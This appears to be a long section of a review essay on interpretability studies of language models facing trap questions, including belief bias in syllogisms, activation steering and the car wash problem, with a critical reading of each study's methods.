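The layer-by-layer scores contain some information that the final output lacks. Hu and colleagues asked 56 people to type the capitals and recorded every keystroke, including deletions. For the animal questions, they used data from an existing experiment in which 108 people chose an answer with a mouse, whose path could bend towards the wrong category before reaching the right one. Adding one of the layer-by-layer scores to measurements from the model's last layer often improved predictions of people's accuracy, speed or hesitation.

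This makes it less likely that the scores are just an indirect measure of final accuracy, but it doesn't show that people and models go through the same stages. A famous wrong city could slow people down, and it could also lead in a model's early layers because it is common in the training text.

### When the correct answer leads first

The order can also be reversed, as in the experiment with wrongly labelled examples, where GPT-J did better in its middle layers than at the end. Halawi and colleagues found that, on nearly every dataset, accuracy after correct examples and accuracy after wrong ones began to diverge between layers 13 and 14. After that, correct examples helped the model, while wrong ones pulled it towards the wrong label.

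They traced much of this to attention. Switching off only the late attention heads, the units that carry out attention, raised accuracy after wrong examples by about 10 percentage points, almost as much as switching off the late layers entirely. Switching off only the late feed-forward networks raised it by less than 1 point. Some of the late heads attended to the labels of similar earlier examples and copied them. Removing just five heads narrowed the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples by an average of 38.9% across 14 datasets, with almost no loss of accuracy when the examples were correct.

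Halawi and colleagues changed the computation and saw the output change, so their evidence about what the late layers do is stronger than a lens reading alone. The gain varied a lot, though. For the larger GPT-NeoX, switching off the late layers raised accuracy only from 45.2% to 46.1%, a difference within the margin of error. The figures also average over datasets, so they don't show how often the right label led and then lost on the same text.

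The two patterns probably differ because of when the model has the information it needs for each answer. It can associate Illinois with Chicago from the name alone, but may need more layers to pick out the capital. Copying a wrong label takes more steps, because the model has to process the examples, find those that resemble the new text and bring their labels forward. In GPT-J, the correct answer therefore leads in the early layers and the misleading one catches up later.

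*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that answers requiring fewer steps appear in earlier layers. The researchers gave models short family stories, such as one in which Michael has a son called John and John has a sister named Elizabeth, and had them complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The stories required between 2 and 10 steps. In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier on stories requiring fewer steps. Most smaller models showed little difference, and the researchers describe the evidence from pretrained models as limited.

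This fits the idea that 10 has a head start over 5 in the bat-and-ball problem. But in a model that has memorised the famous solution, 5 could lead from the start, even in the matched control, where it is wrong. An early lead may therefore show which answer the model produces most readily, whether or not people find it intuitive.

A correct answer can also fade for reasons unrelated to a competing answer. On the 10-step stories, Phi-4-Reasoning reached an accuracy of up to 50% in its middle layers but only 10% at the last layer, where its top choice was often a blank line of underscores. Curth and colleagues think this may be partly because they gave the model plain text instead of the chat format it was trained on. The model was partly switching to a different way of continuing the text, which accuracy alone can't distinguish from replacing the right relation with a wrong one.

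### When does a model settle on an answer?

An early lead would mean less if the ranking of the candidates were still unstable at that layer. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, tested this on ordinary multiple-choice questions, using four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each model and dataset, they took 100 four-option questions and used the logit lens to rank the option letters at every layer. They found the layer where the average rank of the model's eventual answer improved most.

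In the Qwen model, accuracy jumped at layer 25 on all four datasets. On one dataset of common-sense questions, it rose from 26% just before that layer to 87% just after it. Llama's accuracy jumped at layer 18 on three of the datasets and at layer 23 on the fourth. Before the jump, accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Some layer must always show the biggest improvement in the eventual answer's rank, so the size of the jump matters more than its existence. After the jump, Qwen's eventual answer had an average rank between 1.01 and 1.09, so it nearly always ranked first. For Llama on MMLU-Pro, a harder set, the average was still 1.97, which is too high for one layer to have determined the answer on most questions.

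The near-chance accuracy before the jump is evidence that models don't generally have a stable early favourite. But Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal did not build their questions around a single attractive wrong answer. On a question that did, with Chicago as the attractive wrong option, accuracy before the jump should fall below 25% if Chicago led early. The test also tracked only the letters A to D, so the lens would show no preference if a model already favoured a city but had not yet connected it to its option's letter.

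A late decision doesn't imply that the model had to overcome a tempting answer. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) includes an example in which GPT-OSS-120B writes out the sum 8 + 5 = 13. The researchers compared the probabilities at each layer with those at the last layer, and found that words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while "13" settled much deeper in the model. The sum has no obvious trap, so the delay may just come from the addition itself. In a trap problem, the correct answer of 5 cents could also appear late because it takes many layers to compute, even if 10 cents was never a serious candidate.

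### Does an early lead mean the model thought of that answer first?

Suppose the lens puts Chicago ahead at layer 12 and Springfield ahead at layer 20. The layer 12 reading shows only that the hidden state there, when converted directly into word scores, gives Chicago's first token a higher score than Springfield's. The two readings don't establish that the model first thought of Chicago and then corrected itself.

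That score may mean little if neither answer is yet a likely output. In the family stories, Curth and colleagues tracked the combined probability of 14 relation words, including "daughter" and "nephew". In every model, that probability became high only around two-thirds of the way through the layers, and in the Phi and Qwen2.5 models it was zero in the earliest layers. Comparing only "son" and "daughter" at layer 5 would still put one ahead, even though the lens ranked both far below many other words.

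Results from the last few layers also need careful interpretation. Curth and colleagues found that the probability of the relation words dipped there in almost all models, while the distribution over possible outputs became more spread out. If this flattening also shrinks the gap between Chicago and Springfield, the log-odds will move towards zero without any new evidence for Springfield. That alone would raise the change-of-mind score on questions where Chicago leads throughout.

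Reading only the first token can also fail to identify the answer. If a model splits "Springfield" into "Spring" and "field", the score at each layer is for "Spring", which could also begin "Springdale" or a sentence about the season. Hu and colleagues measure final accuracy differently, by adding up the log probabilities of all the tokens in each answer, so the correct answer can lead at the last layer by one measure and trail by the other. The problem is worse for prices. "5 cents" and "50 cents" both begin with the digit 5, so in a model that splits numbers into single digits, a lead for "5" might not be a lead for the correct answer.

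The tuned lens could help with early layers that the logit lens misreads. Hu and colleagues report broadly similar results with both lenses, but their published comparison measures how well the scores predict human behaviour. Two lenses could predict it equally well and still show different answers leading at layer 12. Because the tuned lens can skip over intermediate steps, it might also hide an early lead for Chicago when the model ends with Springfield. An early Chicago lead that still appeared through the tuned lens would be good evidence that the lead is real, but the absence of one would be hard to interpret.

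The J-Lens is a newer method that Anthropic introduced to find intermediate results inside a model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports that the core claims held up on Qwen 3.6 27B, but a GPT-2 replication on LessWrong found that the J-Lens scored worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. Its reliability may therefore depend on the model, so anyone using it on trap problems should first check how reliable it is on their model.

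Later layers may not remove the first answer, even though calling the change a correction implies that they do. Hu and colleagues examined what each layer adds to the hidden state and found layers that raised one answer's score relative to the other's, but none that worked mainly by lowering an answer's score. This suggests that Springfield overtakes Chicago while Chicago remains a candidate. If so, the hidden state would contain both answers even after the lead changes, and a label-free probe might still find Chicago. However, adding the same number to every word's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so there is no natural zero that separates raising an answer from lowering it.

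Amnesic probing would give stronger evidence than a lens reading. If removing the direction that favours Chicago at layer 12 made Springfield lead earlier, or by more at the end, the early preference for Chicago would have been delaying or weakening Springfield's lead. Removing the direction for an equally common but unrelated city would test whether the effect is specific to Chicago.

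## Syllogisms that set validity against believability

If Springfield can overtake Chicago while Chicago remains a candidate, a hidden state may hold a tempting answer and a correct one at the same time. Syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion, are useful for studying this because researchers can vary the logic and the temptation independently. A syllogism is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. Its conclusion is *believable*, or *plausible*, if it is true in the real world.

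*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) gives examples in which validity and believability conflict. One is "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk." The correct answer is "valid", because whales would have to walk if both premises were true. The intuitive answer is "invalid", because the conclusion is false, but it is false only because the first premise is false.

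In another argument, the premises are that all flowers need water and that roses need water, and the conclusion is that roses are flowers. The conclusion is true, so the intuitive answer is "valid". The correct answer is "invalid", because many things that need water are not flowers, so the premises don't establish the conclusion.

Each trap can be paired with a control, an argument of the same form for which the quick answer is correct. The control for the argument about roses is "All insects need oxygen; mice need oxygen; therefore mice are insects". Its conclusion is absurd, so the quick answer is "invalid", which is correct. The control for the argument about whales is "All birds have feathers; robins are birds; therefore robins have feathers". Its conclusion is believable, so the quick answer is "valid", which is also correct.

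### Belief bias in people and models

People tend to accept arguments with believable conclusions and reject those with unbelievable ones, which psychologists call *belief bias*. In a 1983 experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues tested whether language models do the same. They wrote new syllogisms, so the models were less likely to have seen them in training, and gave them to five models and several hundred people.

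The models answered immediately. Lampinen and colleagues measured how much more probable each possible answer was after the problem than after a neutral prompt. This corrects for a model's general tendency to produce certain words. Without the correction, several models answered "valid" for every argument, but the others still showed belief bias.

People and all five models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed. Their main error was to accept believable conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises. People and three of the models were more sensitive to the logic when the conclusion was unbelievable, but Chinchilla and PaLM 2-M showed no such difference. Lampinen and colleagues suggested that a model may have learned to arbitrate between intuitive and logical answers, and proposed looking for this process inside models. The replies alone can't show that models arbitrate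 in this way, because a single judgment that mixes logic with belief would produce the same errors.

The bias seems to be much weaker in better models. Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms and found that 12 of the models did better when logic and belief agreed. The average gap was 10.8 percentage points, but it was under 2 points for the best models and as high as 46.9 for the weaker ones.

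The largest gaps may have little to do with belief. Half the syllogisms used invented words, such as "blargs" and "zimons", and the researchers counted their conclusions as unbelievable. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 arguments in the "agree" group were invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 in the "conflict" group. A model that rejected every argument would therefore show an accuracy gap of about 52 points without considering the conclusions.

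### Measuring the bias in ten models

In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) avoid this problem by comparing each argument only with others of the same validity. They studied ten Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

The study used 1,280 syllogisms about ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines, and covered all 64 combinations of premises in classical logic, of which 27 allow a valid conclusion. Half the conclusions were plausible and half were not, and about 42% of the arguments were valid. In the *zero-shot* condition, the model was instructed to reply only with "valid" or "invalid". In the other condition, it was instructed to reason step by step first.

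Here is how often Qwen2.5-32B was right on the arguments that the researchers held back for testing.

| Type of argument | Immediate answer | After a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible conclusion | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Valid, implausible conclusion | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid, plausible conclusion | 67.5% | 86.7% |
| Invalid, implausible conclusion | 98.0% | 100.0% |

The *content effect* is the average advantage that a helpful conclusion gives. For the immediate answers:

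content effect = ½ [(100.0 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)] ≈ 34.8 points, or 0.348

The content effect would be 0 for a model that ignored plausibility and 1 for a model that judged validity purely by plausibility. Across the ten models, the content effect in immediate answers ranged from 0.063 (Qwen3-32B) to 0.418 (Qwen2.5-7B).

In seven of the ten models, valid arguments with implausible conclusions were harder than invalid arguments with plausible ones. Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 29% of these valid arguments but rejected 81% of the invalid ones. The seven models mostly erred by rejecting valid arguments like the one about whales, whereas the people and models that Lampinen and colleagues tested mostly erred by accepting invalid arguments like the one about roses.

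### Extracting the two directions

To find out how a model represents validity, Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded its hidden state at each layer, at the last token before it gave its verdict. They averaged the states for arguments the model called valid, did the same for those it called invalid, and subtracted:

validity direction = average state for "valid" − average state for "invalid"

They grouped the states by the model's own answers, right or wrong, to capture what the model treated as valid.

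The plausibility direction came from a separate task. The researchers gave the model 1,056 distinct conclusions one at a time, without premises, and asked whether each was true or false. They then subtracted the average state for "false" from the average state for "true".

They compared the directions by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if two directions point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For their two main models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the average similarity between the validity and plausibility directions was roughly 0.5 to 0.64. As controls, they extracted directions for harmless versus harmful requests and for broader versus narrower terms (dogs and labradors, for example). The average similarity of these directions to the validity direction was only between −0.17 and 0.13. The second control used the same ten sets of terms, so shared vocabulary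 can't explain the high similarity between validity and plausibility.

### A two-dimensional example

A real hidden state has thousands of numbers, but two are enough to illustrate the overlap. Suppose a valid argument adds (1, 0) to the state and an invalid one subtracts it, while a plausible conclusion adds (0.6, 0.8) and an implausible one subtracts it. Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine similarity is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, about the same as in the study.

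Suppose also that the model calls an argument valid if the first number, x, is positive. The table shows x for the four examples before and after a push along the plausibility direction. The push is the full difference between the average plausible and average implausible states, (1.2, 1.6). We subtract it if the model's verdict is "valid" and add it if the verdict is "invalid", so the push always goes against the verdict.

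| Argument | State (x, y) | Validity score x | x after the push | Corrected score x − 0.75y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robins: valid, plausible | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Whales: valid, implausible | (0.4, −0.8) | 0.4 | −0.8 | 1 |
| Roses: invalid, plausible | (−0.4, 0.8) | −0.4 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Mice: invalid, implausible | (−1.6, −0.8) | −1.6 | −0.4 | −1 |

Before the push, x gives the right verdict on all four arguments. But x is much closer to zero for the whale and rose arguments than for the robin and mouse arguments, so if the states were noisy, the model would make most of its mistakes on the first two, which would look like belief bias.

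The push then reverses the verdict on whales and roses, even though it follows the plausibility direction. If plausibility had instead added (0, 1), which is perpendicular to validity, a push along it would have left every verdict unchanged, as expected if the model encoded the two properties separately.

If the state held only plausibility, the whale and mouse arguments would have identical states, and no probe could distinguish the valid argument from the invalid one. With overlapping directions, probes can decode both properties perfectly. The corrected score in the last column recovers validity without any influence from plausibility, because it measures the state perpendicular to the plausibility direction. The model in this example is vulnerable only because its later layers use x.

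Overlap is therefore a third case, in which the correct verdict is present in the model's internal state but the model reads it in a way that lets belief interfere. A supervised probe could learn the corrected score from examples. A label-free probe might pick up validity, believability, or a mixture of the two.

### Do more aligned models show more bias?

Bertolazzi and colleagues tested whether models with more similar directions also had larger content effects. They tested each model with three wordings of the prompt, each with and without a chain of thought. They excluded three cases in which small models skipped the requested reasoning, which left 57 data points. They averaged the similarity over the layers where both directions controlled the model's judgments well, then fitted a regression that accounted for prompt type and differences between models.

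An increase of 0.1 in cosine similarity was associated with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.056 estimate runs from 0.010 to 0.101, so the relationship could be substantial or very weak. The data also come from only ten models in three families, and different wordings of the same question are not independent tests.

A more basic problem is that the validity direction depends on the model's own answers. For Qwen2.5-32B, if the four types of argument were equally common, about 68% of the arguments it called valid would have plausible conclusions, compared with 33% of those it called invalid. The difference between the two groups' averages would then partly reflect plausibility as well as validity. A more biased model would have a more uneven split, and therefore more similar validity and plausibility directions, even if it represented validity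 separately from plausibility.

The researchers could check this by grouping the states by correct labels, with the same number of plausible conclusions in each group. If the two directions still overlapped, and did so more in the more biased models, there would be a much stronger case that the overlap causes the bias.

### Steering along each direction

*Steering* means adding a direction to the hidden state, or subtracting it, while the model runs. Bertolazzi and colleagues always steered against the model's original answer and counted how often the answer flipped. Steering did almost nothing in early layers, but in late layers the validity direction flipped nearly every validity judgment, and the plausibility direction flipped nearly every plausibility judgment. This shows that steering can control the answer, but not that it improves reasoning. If every verdict flipped, a model that had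 been right 82% of the time would be right 18% of the time.

They then used the plausibility direction to steer validity judgments and the validity direction to steer plausibility judgments. Nine of the ten models had at least one layer where both directions flipped more than 75% of judgments. The exception was Qwen3-4B, at about 50%. Qwen3-14B was less biased than Qwen2.5-32B and had fewer layers where steering worked across tasks.

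This is stronger evidence than the cosine similarity, because the plausibility direction came from statements without premises and still changed the model's verdicts on arguments. But logic and belief conflicted in only half of the syllogisms, so an intervention that flips more than 75% of verdicts must also flip many on easy syllogisms where the two agree, like those about robins and mice.

The two directions may partly represent willingness to accept a claim. "True" and "valid" are both approving answers, and the researchers read the states just before the model answered. The low similarity with "harmless" counts against a general signal for good and bad, but the controls don't rule out willingness to accept a claim, because neither asks the model to accept or reject one. A further test could have the model answer with arbitrary letters whose meanings change from prompt to prompt. If the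 plausibility direction still changed validity judgments, a preference for approving words couldn't be the explanation.

Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the overlap comes from the training data. Most valid arguments that people write also have true premises, and therefore true conclusions, so the data contain few cases where a model would need to separate validity from truth.

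### Reading both properties from the same argument

The plausibility direction in the steering experiments came from separate statements, so those experiments don't show that a model represents the plausibility of a conclusion while it judges an argument. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*. They generated about 16,000 syllogisms and trained supervised probes on the hidden states of eight models after each had processed an argument. Both validity and plausibility could be decoded from these states, most easily in the third quarter of the layers.

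They also found evidence that the state can contain more information about validity than the model's answer uses. For each new argument, they found the most similar hidden states in a labelled training set, took a majority vote of their labels on whether the argument was valid, and steered the model accordingly. This raised accuracy by up to about 15 percentage points, so the vote must often have been right where the model would have been wrong. But the arguments came from a fixed set of logical templates, and the most similar states could belong to arguments with the same template. In that case, the vote could be right even if the state identified only the wording, because the labels already record which arguments are valid.

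Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, traced the computation in more detail in GPT-2 Medium, a much older and smaller model. They gave it premises such as "All A are B. All B are C." and compared its scores for C and B as the next word after "Therefore, all A are". Early attention heads favoured B because they repeated the first premise. A head in layer 11 then lowered B's score, and later heads raised C's. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found no layers that worked mainly by lowering an answer's score.

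Kim and colleagues next tested whether the heads they had identified could do the task alone, by replacing the outputs of all the other heads with averages. The model still performed normally on arguments written with letters and on those with true premises, but not on those with false premises, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond." Removing the identified heads hurt performance on all three kinds of argument. They concluded that knowledge of the world enters through additional heads and interferes with the logic.

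That fits the idea that two sources of information mix, but the wrong answer, "All pilots are people," is tempting both because it is true and because it repeats the first premise. The experiment therefore separates belief from copying less cleanly than a choice between "valid" and "invalid" does.

### Steering against the bias

Bertolazzi and colleagues also built a *debiasing vector*. They averaged a model's hidden states over all the validity questions, whatever the answer, and subtracted the average over all the plausibility questions:

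debiasing vector = average state when judging validity − average state when judging plausibility

They multiplied this by 1.5 and added it to the state at one layer while the model judged validity. At layer 43 of Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072 and accuracy rose from 81.6% to 82.2%.

The reported accuracy is the average over the four types of argument, and the content effect is the gap between the two easy types, where logic and belief agree, and the two hard types, where they conflict. If the researchers calculated accuracy in the same way after steering, the small change in the average combines a rise from 64% to about 79% on the hard types with a fall from 99% to about 86% on the easy ones. Some of the reduction in bias therefore came from new mistakes on easy arguments.

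In Qwen3-14B, at layer 26, the content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043 and accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%. The second accuracy figure may be a copying error, because the main results list the same 96.70% for this model with a chain of thought. The researchers also chose the layer for each model based on accuracy and the content effect, which can make the results look better than they would on new arguments.

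The vector mostly captures the difference between the two tasks, including the presence of premises and the wording of the instructions, because averaging over "valid" and "invalid" verdicts largely cancels the difference between the two verdicts. The researchers intended it to isolate validity from plausibility, but adding it may work more like a stronger reminder to judge the argument and ignore whether the conclusion is true.

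In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to convert the hidden state for an argument such as "All flowers need water" into the state for an abstract version, "All X need Y". They scored models by accuracy × (1 − bias), where bias is the gap in accuracy between arguments where logic and belief agree and those where they conflict. Steering models towards the converted states raised the average score of six models on English arguments from 58.1 to 97.0.

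If the networks only removed the subject matter, the steered models should do about as well as they do on abstract arguments. All six did better, by 4% to 17%. The training probably explains this, because it pulled each state towards abstract arguments with the same correct verdict and away from those with the opposite one. The networks may therefore have learned to detect validity themselves and pass the result to the model.

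### Before and after written reasoning

Bertolazzi and colleagues compared the model's state just before its verdict in the zero-shot and chain-of-thought conditions. In the zero-shot condition this was the pre-reasoning state, because the verdict was the model's first word, while in the chain-of-thought condition it came after the written reasoning. They did not examine the state at the end of a prompt that asks for reasoning, before the model starts to write.

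Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly reduced the bias in most of the models. Content effects with reasoning ranged from −0.006 to 0.147. Qwen3-14B's fell from 0.213 to below 0.02, but Qwen3-32B's barely changed, from 0.063 to 0.064. The similarity between the validity and plausibility directions did not differ significantly with and without reasoning, and steering still worked across tasks. So a change in how closely the two directions align can't explain why reasoning helped.

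The two-dimensional example suggests one possible explanation. If reasoning made the validity signal three times as strong, the score for whales would rise from 0.4 to 2.4 and the score for roses would fall from −0.4 to −2.4. The directions would still have a similarity of 0.6, but a little noise would no longer change the verdict. In plots of Qwen2.5-32B's hidden states, the states for "valid" and "invalid" formed tighter groups, farther from the boundary between them, after a chain of thought, which fits this explanation.

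But by that point the model may already have written whether the conclusion follows. A state just after that sentence can separate valid from invalid arguments by encoding the written verdict, so a clear separation there doesn't show that the correct answer was present earlier.

Maraia and colleagues are more pessimistic about chain of thought and argue that written reasoning can inherit the same bias. In their study, chain of thought raised Mistral-7B's score only from 30.2 to 34.3. Bertolazzi and colleagues didn't test that model, but the two studies share three others. Maraia and colleagues report a chain-of-thought score of 81.7 for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with about 76 when calculated from the accuracy and content effect that Bertolazzi and colleagues report. Maraia and colleagues' scores are lower for the other two models, at 83.1 against at least 95 for Qwen3-14B and 86.8 against about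 94 for Gemma 3 12B. The choice of models can therefore explain only part of the disagreement. The rest may come from differences in the prompts or the syllogisms.

### Can these results be applied to the bat-and-ball problem?

The main obstacle is that believability is a property of the conclusion, not a rival answer. A model judging the argument about whales can correctly represent both that whales don't walk and that the argument is valid, so finding plausibility in its hidden state isn't a sign of error. The intuitive answer is "invalid", and the model goes wrong only if it bases its verdict on plausibility.

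In the bat-and-ball problem, 10 cents and 5 cents are competing answers to the same question. If a model's internal state represented both prices, either that state would also have to indicate which one is the answer, or later layers would have to determine it. The syllogism studies don't show how a model would do this, but they make it plausible that the correct answer to a trap problem can be read from an internal state that still leads to the wrong reply.

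A verdict also has only two values, so a single direction can represent it across every syllogism. Prices vary from problem to problem, and the correct price is always half the intuitive one, so directions fitted to the two prices would point the same way. Their cosine similarity would be near 1 whether or not the model confuses the two answers.

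## The car wash question and other problems with an unstated requirement

Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? The correct answer is "drive", because the car has to be at the car wash. The question leaves this requirement unstated and mentions only the distance. That suggests walking, because people normally choose between walking and driving by distance and would walk 50 metres for most other errands.

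This problem avoids two difficulties of the earlier trap problems, because "walk" and "drive" are competing answers to the same question and neither can be calculated from the other. It also has a simple matched control, in which the person only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash and so should walk.

The question spread online in February 2026, after a user of the social network Mastodon found that four chat assistants all recommended walking. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up test in which only five of 53 models answered correctly across repeated trials.

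### Can the models state the requirement?

A model that recommends walking can usually explain the problem when prompted. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question twenty times, with the car wash 100 metres away, and it recommended walking every time. Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, and the model corrected itself in 95% of cases. Jo acknowledges that this follow-up question nearly gives away the answer.

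Supplying the relevant facts helped much less than making the model write down the goal. When the prompt described the user's car and mentioned that it was parked in the driveway, 30% of the replies were correct, compared with 85% when the prompt instead told the model to set out the situation, task, action and result. The written task was about the car in all 17 correct replies and about the person in the three wrong ones. Once the model has written that the car must get to the car wash, the requirement is part of the text it uses to produce its answer. The replies don't show whether its hidden states already contained the requirement before it started writing.

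The order of reasoning and answering may matter too. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, a follow-up on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Jo (2026) found that the same instruction produced 100 correct replies out of 100 in a short prompt. In the much longer prompt of an interview-coaching app, it produced none out of 20 with one user profile and six out of 20 with another. In one reply, the model began with "Short answer: Walk." and then worked out that the car had to be at the car wash. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before reasoning, but the long and short prompts differed in many other ways.

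Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested a wider range of unstated requirements. Their 1,145 problems are requests for help with something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and include numbers that invite a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the impossibility and declined to go along with the request in 54.8% of cases, and eight models did so in fewer than 30%. These rates don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept the problems that had made a model fail.

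To test whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge, Wu and colleagues took replies in which four of the models had noticed the problem but helped anyway, and asked about the underlying fact again without the original task. The models then answered correctly in more than 90% of these cases. The researchers concluded that the task suppresses knowledge the model has.

The result is less surprising than it sounds, because all of those replies had already mentioned the problem. The experiment did not cover replies that never mentioned it, which are more informative and made up between 29% and 60% of each model's total. A model may also be able to state a fact when asked even if that fact played no part in its first answer, as with the question about the Sagrada Família.

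### How distance and the requirement combine

To measure the models' immediate preferences, Li, Zhang and colleagues used seven open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run. They added "Final:" after each prompt and compared the probabilities of the two answers, without letting the model write anything:

score = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means the model favoured "walk" over "drive". With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models had positive scores on all six wordings of the question, with averages from +2.2 to +13.8. GPT-OSS-120B had negative scores on all six, averaging −2.4. The results were similar for filling the tank at a petrol station and replacing a flat tyre at a tyre shop. Across the three errands, the six models other than GPT-OSS-120B favoured the correct answer on only 9 of 108 prompts.

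The tyre problem is a questionable test because driving on a flat tyre can damage the wheel. The researchers' own classification of unstated requirements lists driving on a flat tyre as an example of something a person can't properly do. The car wash and petrol station problems don't have this flaw.

The researchers then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they used the same distances for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is right for short trips and driving for long ones. They wanted to know whether the requirement *gates* the decision, so that distance no longer matters, or only *shifts* it towards driving. Here is an invented example of each.

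| Distance | Coffee shop | Car wash, requirement shifts the score by −3 | Car wash, requirement gates the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | +5 (walk) | +2 (walk) | −4 (drive) |
| 100 m | +4 (walk) | +1 (walk) | −4 (drive) |
| 1 km | +1 (walk) | −2 (drive) | −4 (drive) |
| 10 km | −3 (drive) | −6 (drive) | −4 (drive) |

In the third column, the requirement favours driving at every distance, but at 100 metres the preference for walking outweighs it. In the last column, the score is the same at every distance.

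None of the seven models had the flat curve that gating predicts. In all 21 combinations of model and errand, the curve was similar in shape to the coffee-shop curve, with a correlation of at least 0.80. For the car wash, the average shift ranged from −2.0 to −10.1, and the six failing models began to prefer driving only once the distance reached a threshold somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

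This also explains why GPT-OSS-120B got the car wash question right. At 10 metres, GPT-OSS-20B scored +4.6 for coffee and +2.7 for the car wash, while GPT-OSS-120B scored +0.9 and −2.1. The requirement had a somewhat similar effect in both, lowering the score by 1.9 in the smaller model and 3.0 in the larger one. The larger model answered correctly mainly because it had little preference for walking even for coffee. If its coffee score had been +4.6, a drop of 3.0 would have left it recommending walking.

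The high correlations don't establish that the shift is roughly constant, as Li, Zhang and colleagues describe it, because correlation doesn't measure how steep the curves are. If the car-wash score were always one tenth of the coffee score minus 2, the car-wash curve would be almost flat and close to gating, but its correlation with the coffee curve would still be exactly 1.

Their own figures suggest that the shift varies with distance in some models. For the petrol station, Qwen3-8B's score at 10 metres was 12.3 lower than for coffee, but the average difference over all distances was only 5.3. In that model, the errand seems to reduce the influence of a short distance as well as favour driving. GPT-OSS-20B fits the simple account much better, with a car wash difference of 1.9 at 10 metres and 2.0 on average.

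The coffee shop is also an imperfect control because the car-wash prompt mentions a car, and that word alone could make "drive" more probable. A prompt about getting a gift card from the same car wash would have been a closer comparison. Still, the sweeps show that a model's internal state can carry information that favours "drive" while its answer is "walk". They can't show whether that information is an inferred requirement or an association between cars and driving.

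### Separating selective models from cautious ones

A model that always recommends driving will pass every car-wash question without considering where the car is. To catch this, Li, Zhang and colleagues test each problem with and without its requirement. They call a model selective if it chooses the action that meets the requirement, which we can call the cautious action, only when the requirement applies:

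selectivity = P(cautious action, requirement present) − P(cautious action, requirement absent)

A model that always answers "drive" scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always answers "walk" scores 0 − 0 = 0. A model scores 1 only if it answers "drive" for washing the car and "walk" for buying the gift card.

They built a benchmark for this, CORE-100, with 100 pairs of everyday problems that differ by a small edit. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry. The two versions differ in length by at most two words, and at least four of five human raters had to agree on the better action for each version. They collected seven answers to each version from ten models in July 2026. These are four of the models, with the raters for comparison.

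| | Cautious action, requirement present | Cautious action, requirement absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

All ten models assumed a requirement that didn't exist more often than they missed a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a real one, so it would rank first on a test of only traps, but it ranked fourth in selectivity. The human score is probably too high because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the problems.

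On the 16 problems of the car-wash type, where an object has to be at the destination, the models missed real requirements. They chose the cautious action 73% of the time on average, compared with 92% or more for every other type. Individual models ranged from 28% for Llama 4 Scout to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-5.4 at 47%.

GPT-OSS-120B scored only 48% on these problems, although it had preferred "drive" in every wording of the car-wash question. This supports the view that its success there didn't come from reliably detecting that an object has to be present. However, the car-wash sweeps forced an immediate answer, while CORE-100 used the models' default reasoning settings, which let some of them reason first. CORE-100 therefore doesn't show what a model would answer before reasoning.

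### A probe for the unstated requirement

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), three of the same researchers, studied the internal workings of two of the models. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, they argue that a model can represent a requirement without that requirement affecting its answer. They used 100 scenarios from the group's earlier collection, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB). They call this set CORE100, but it differs from the CORE-100 that human raters later validated.

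Each scenario came in four versions: one left the requirement unstated, one removed it, one stated it outright, and one added a neutral sentence of similar length. The researchers set four conditions for saying that a model has the requirement and uses it.

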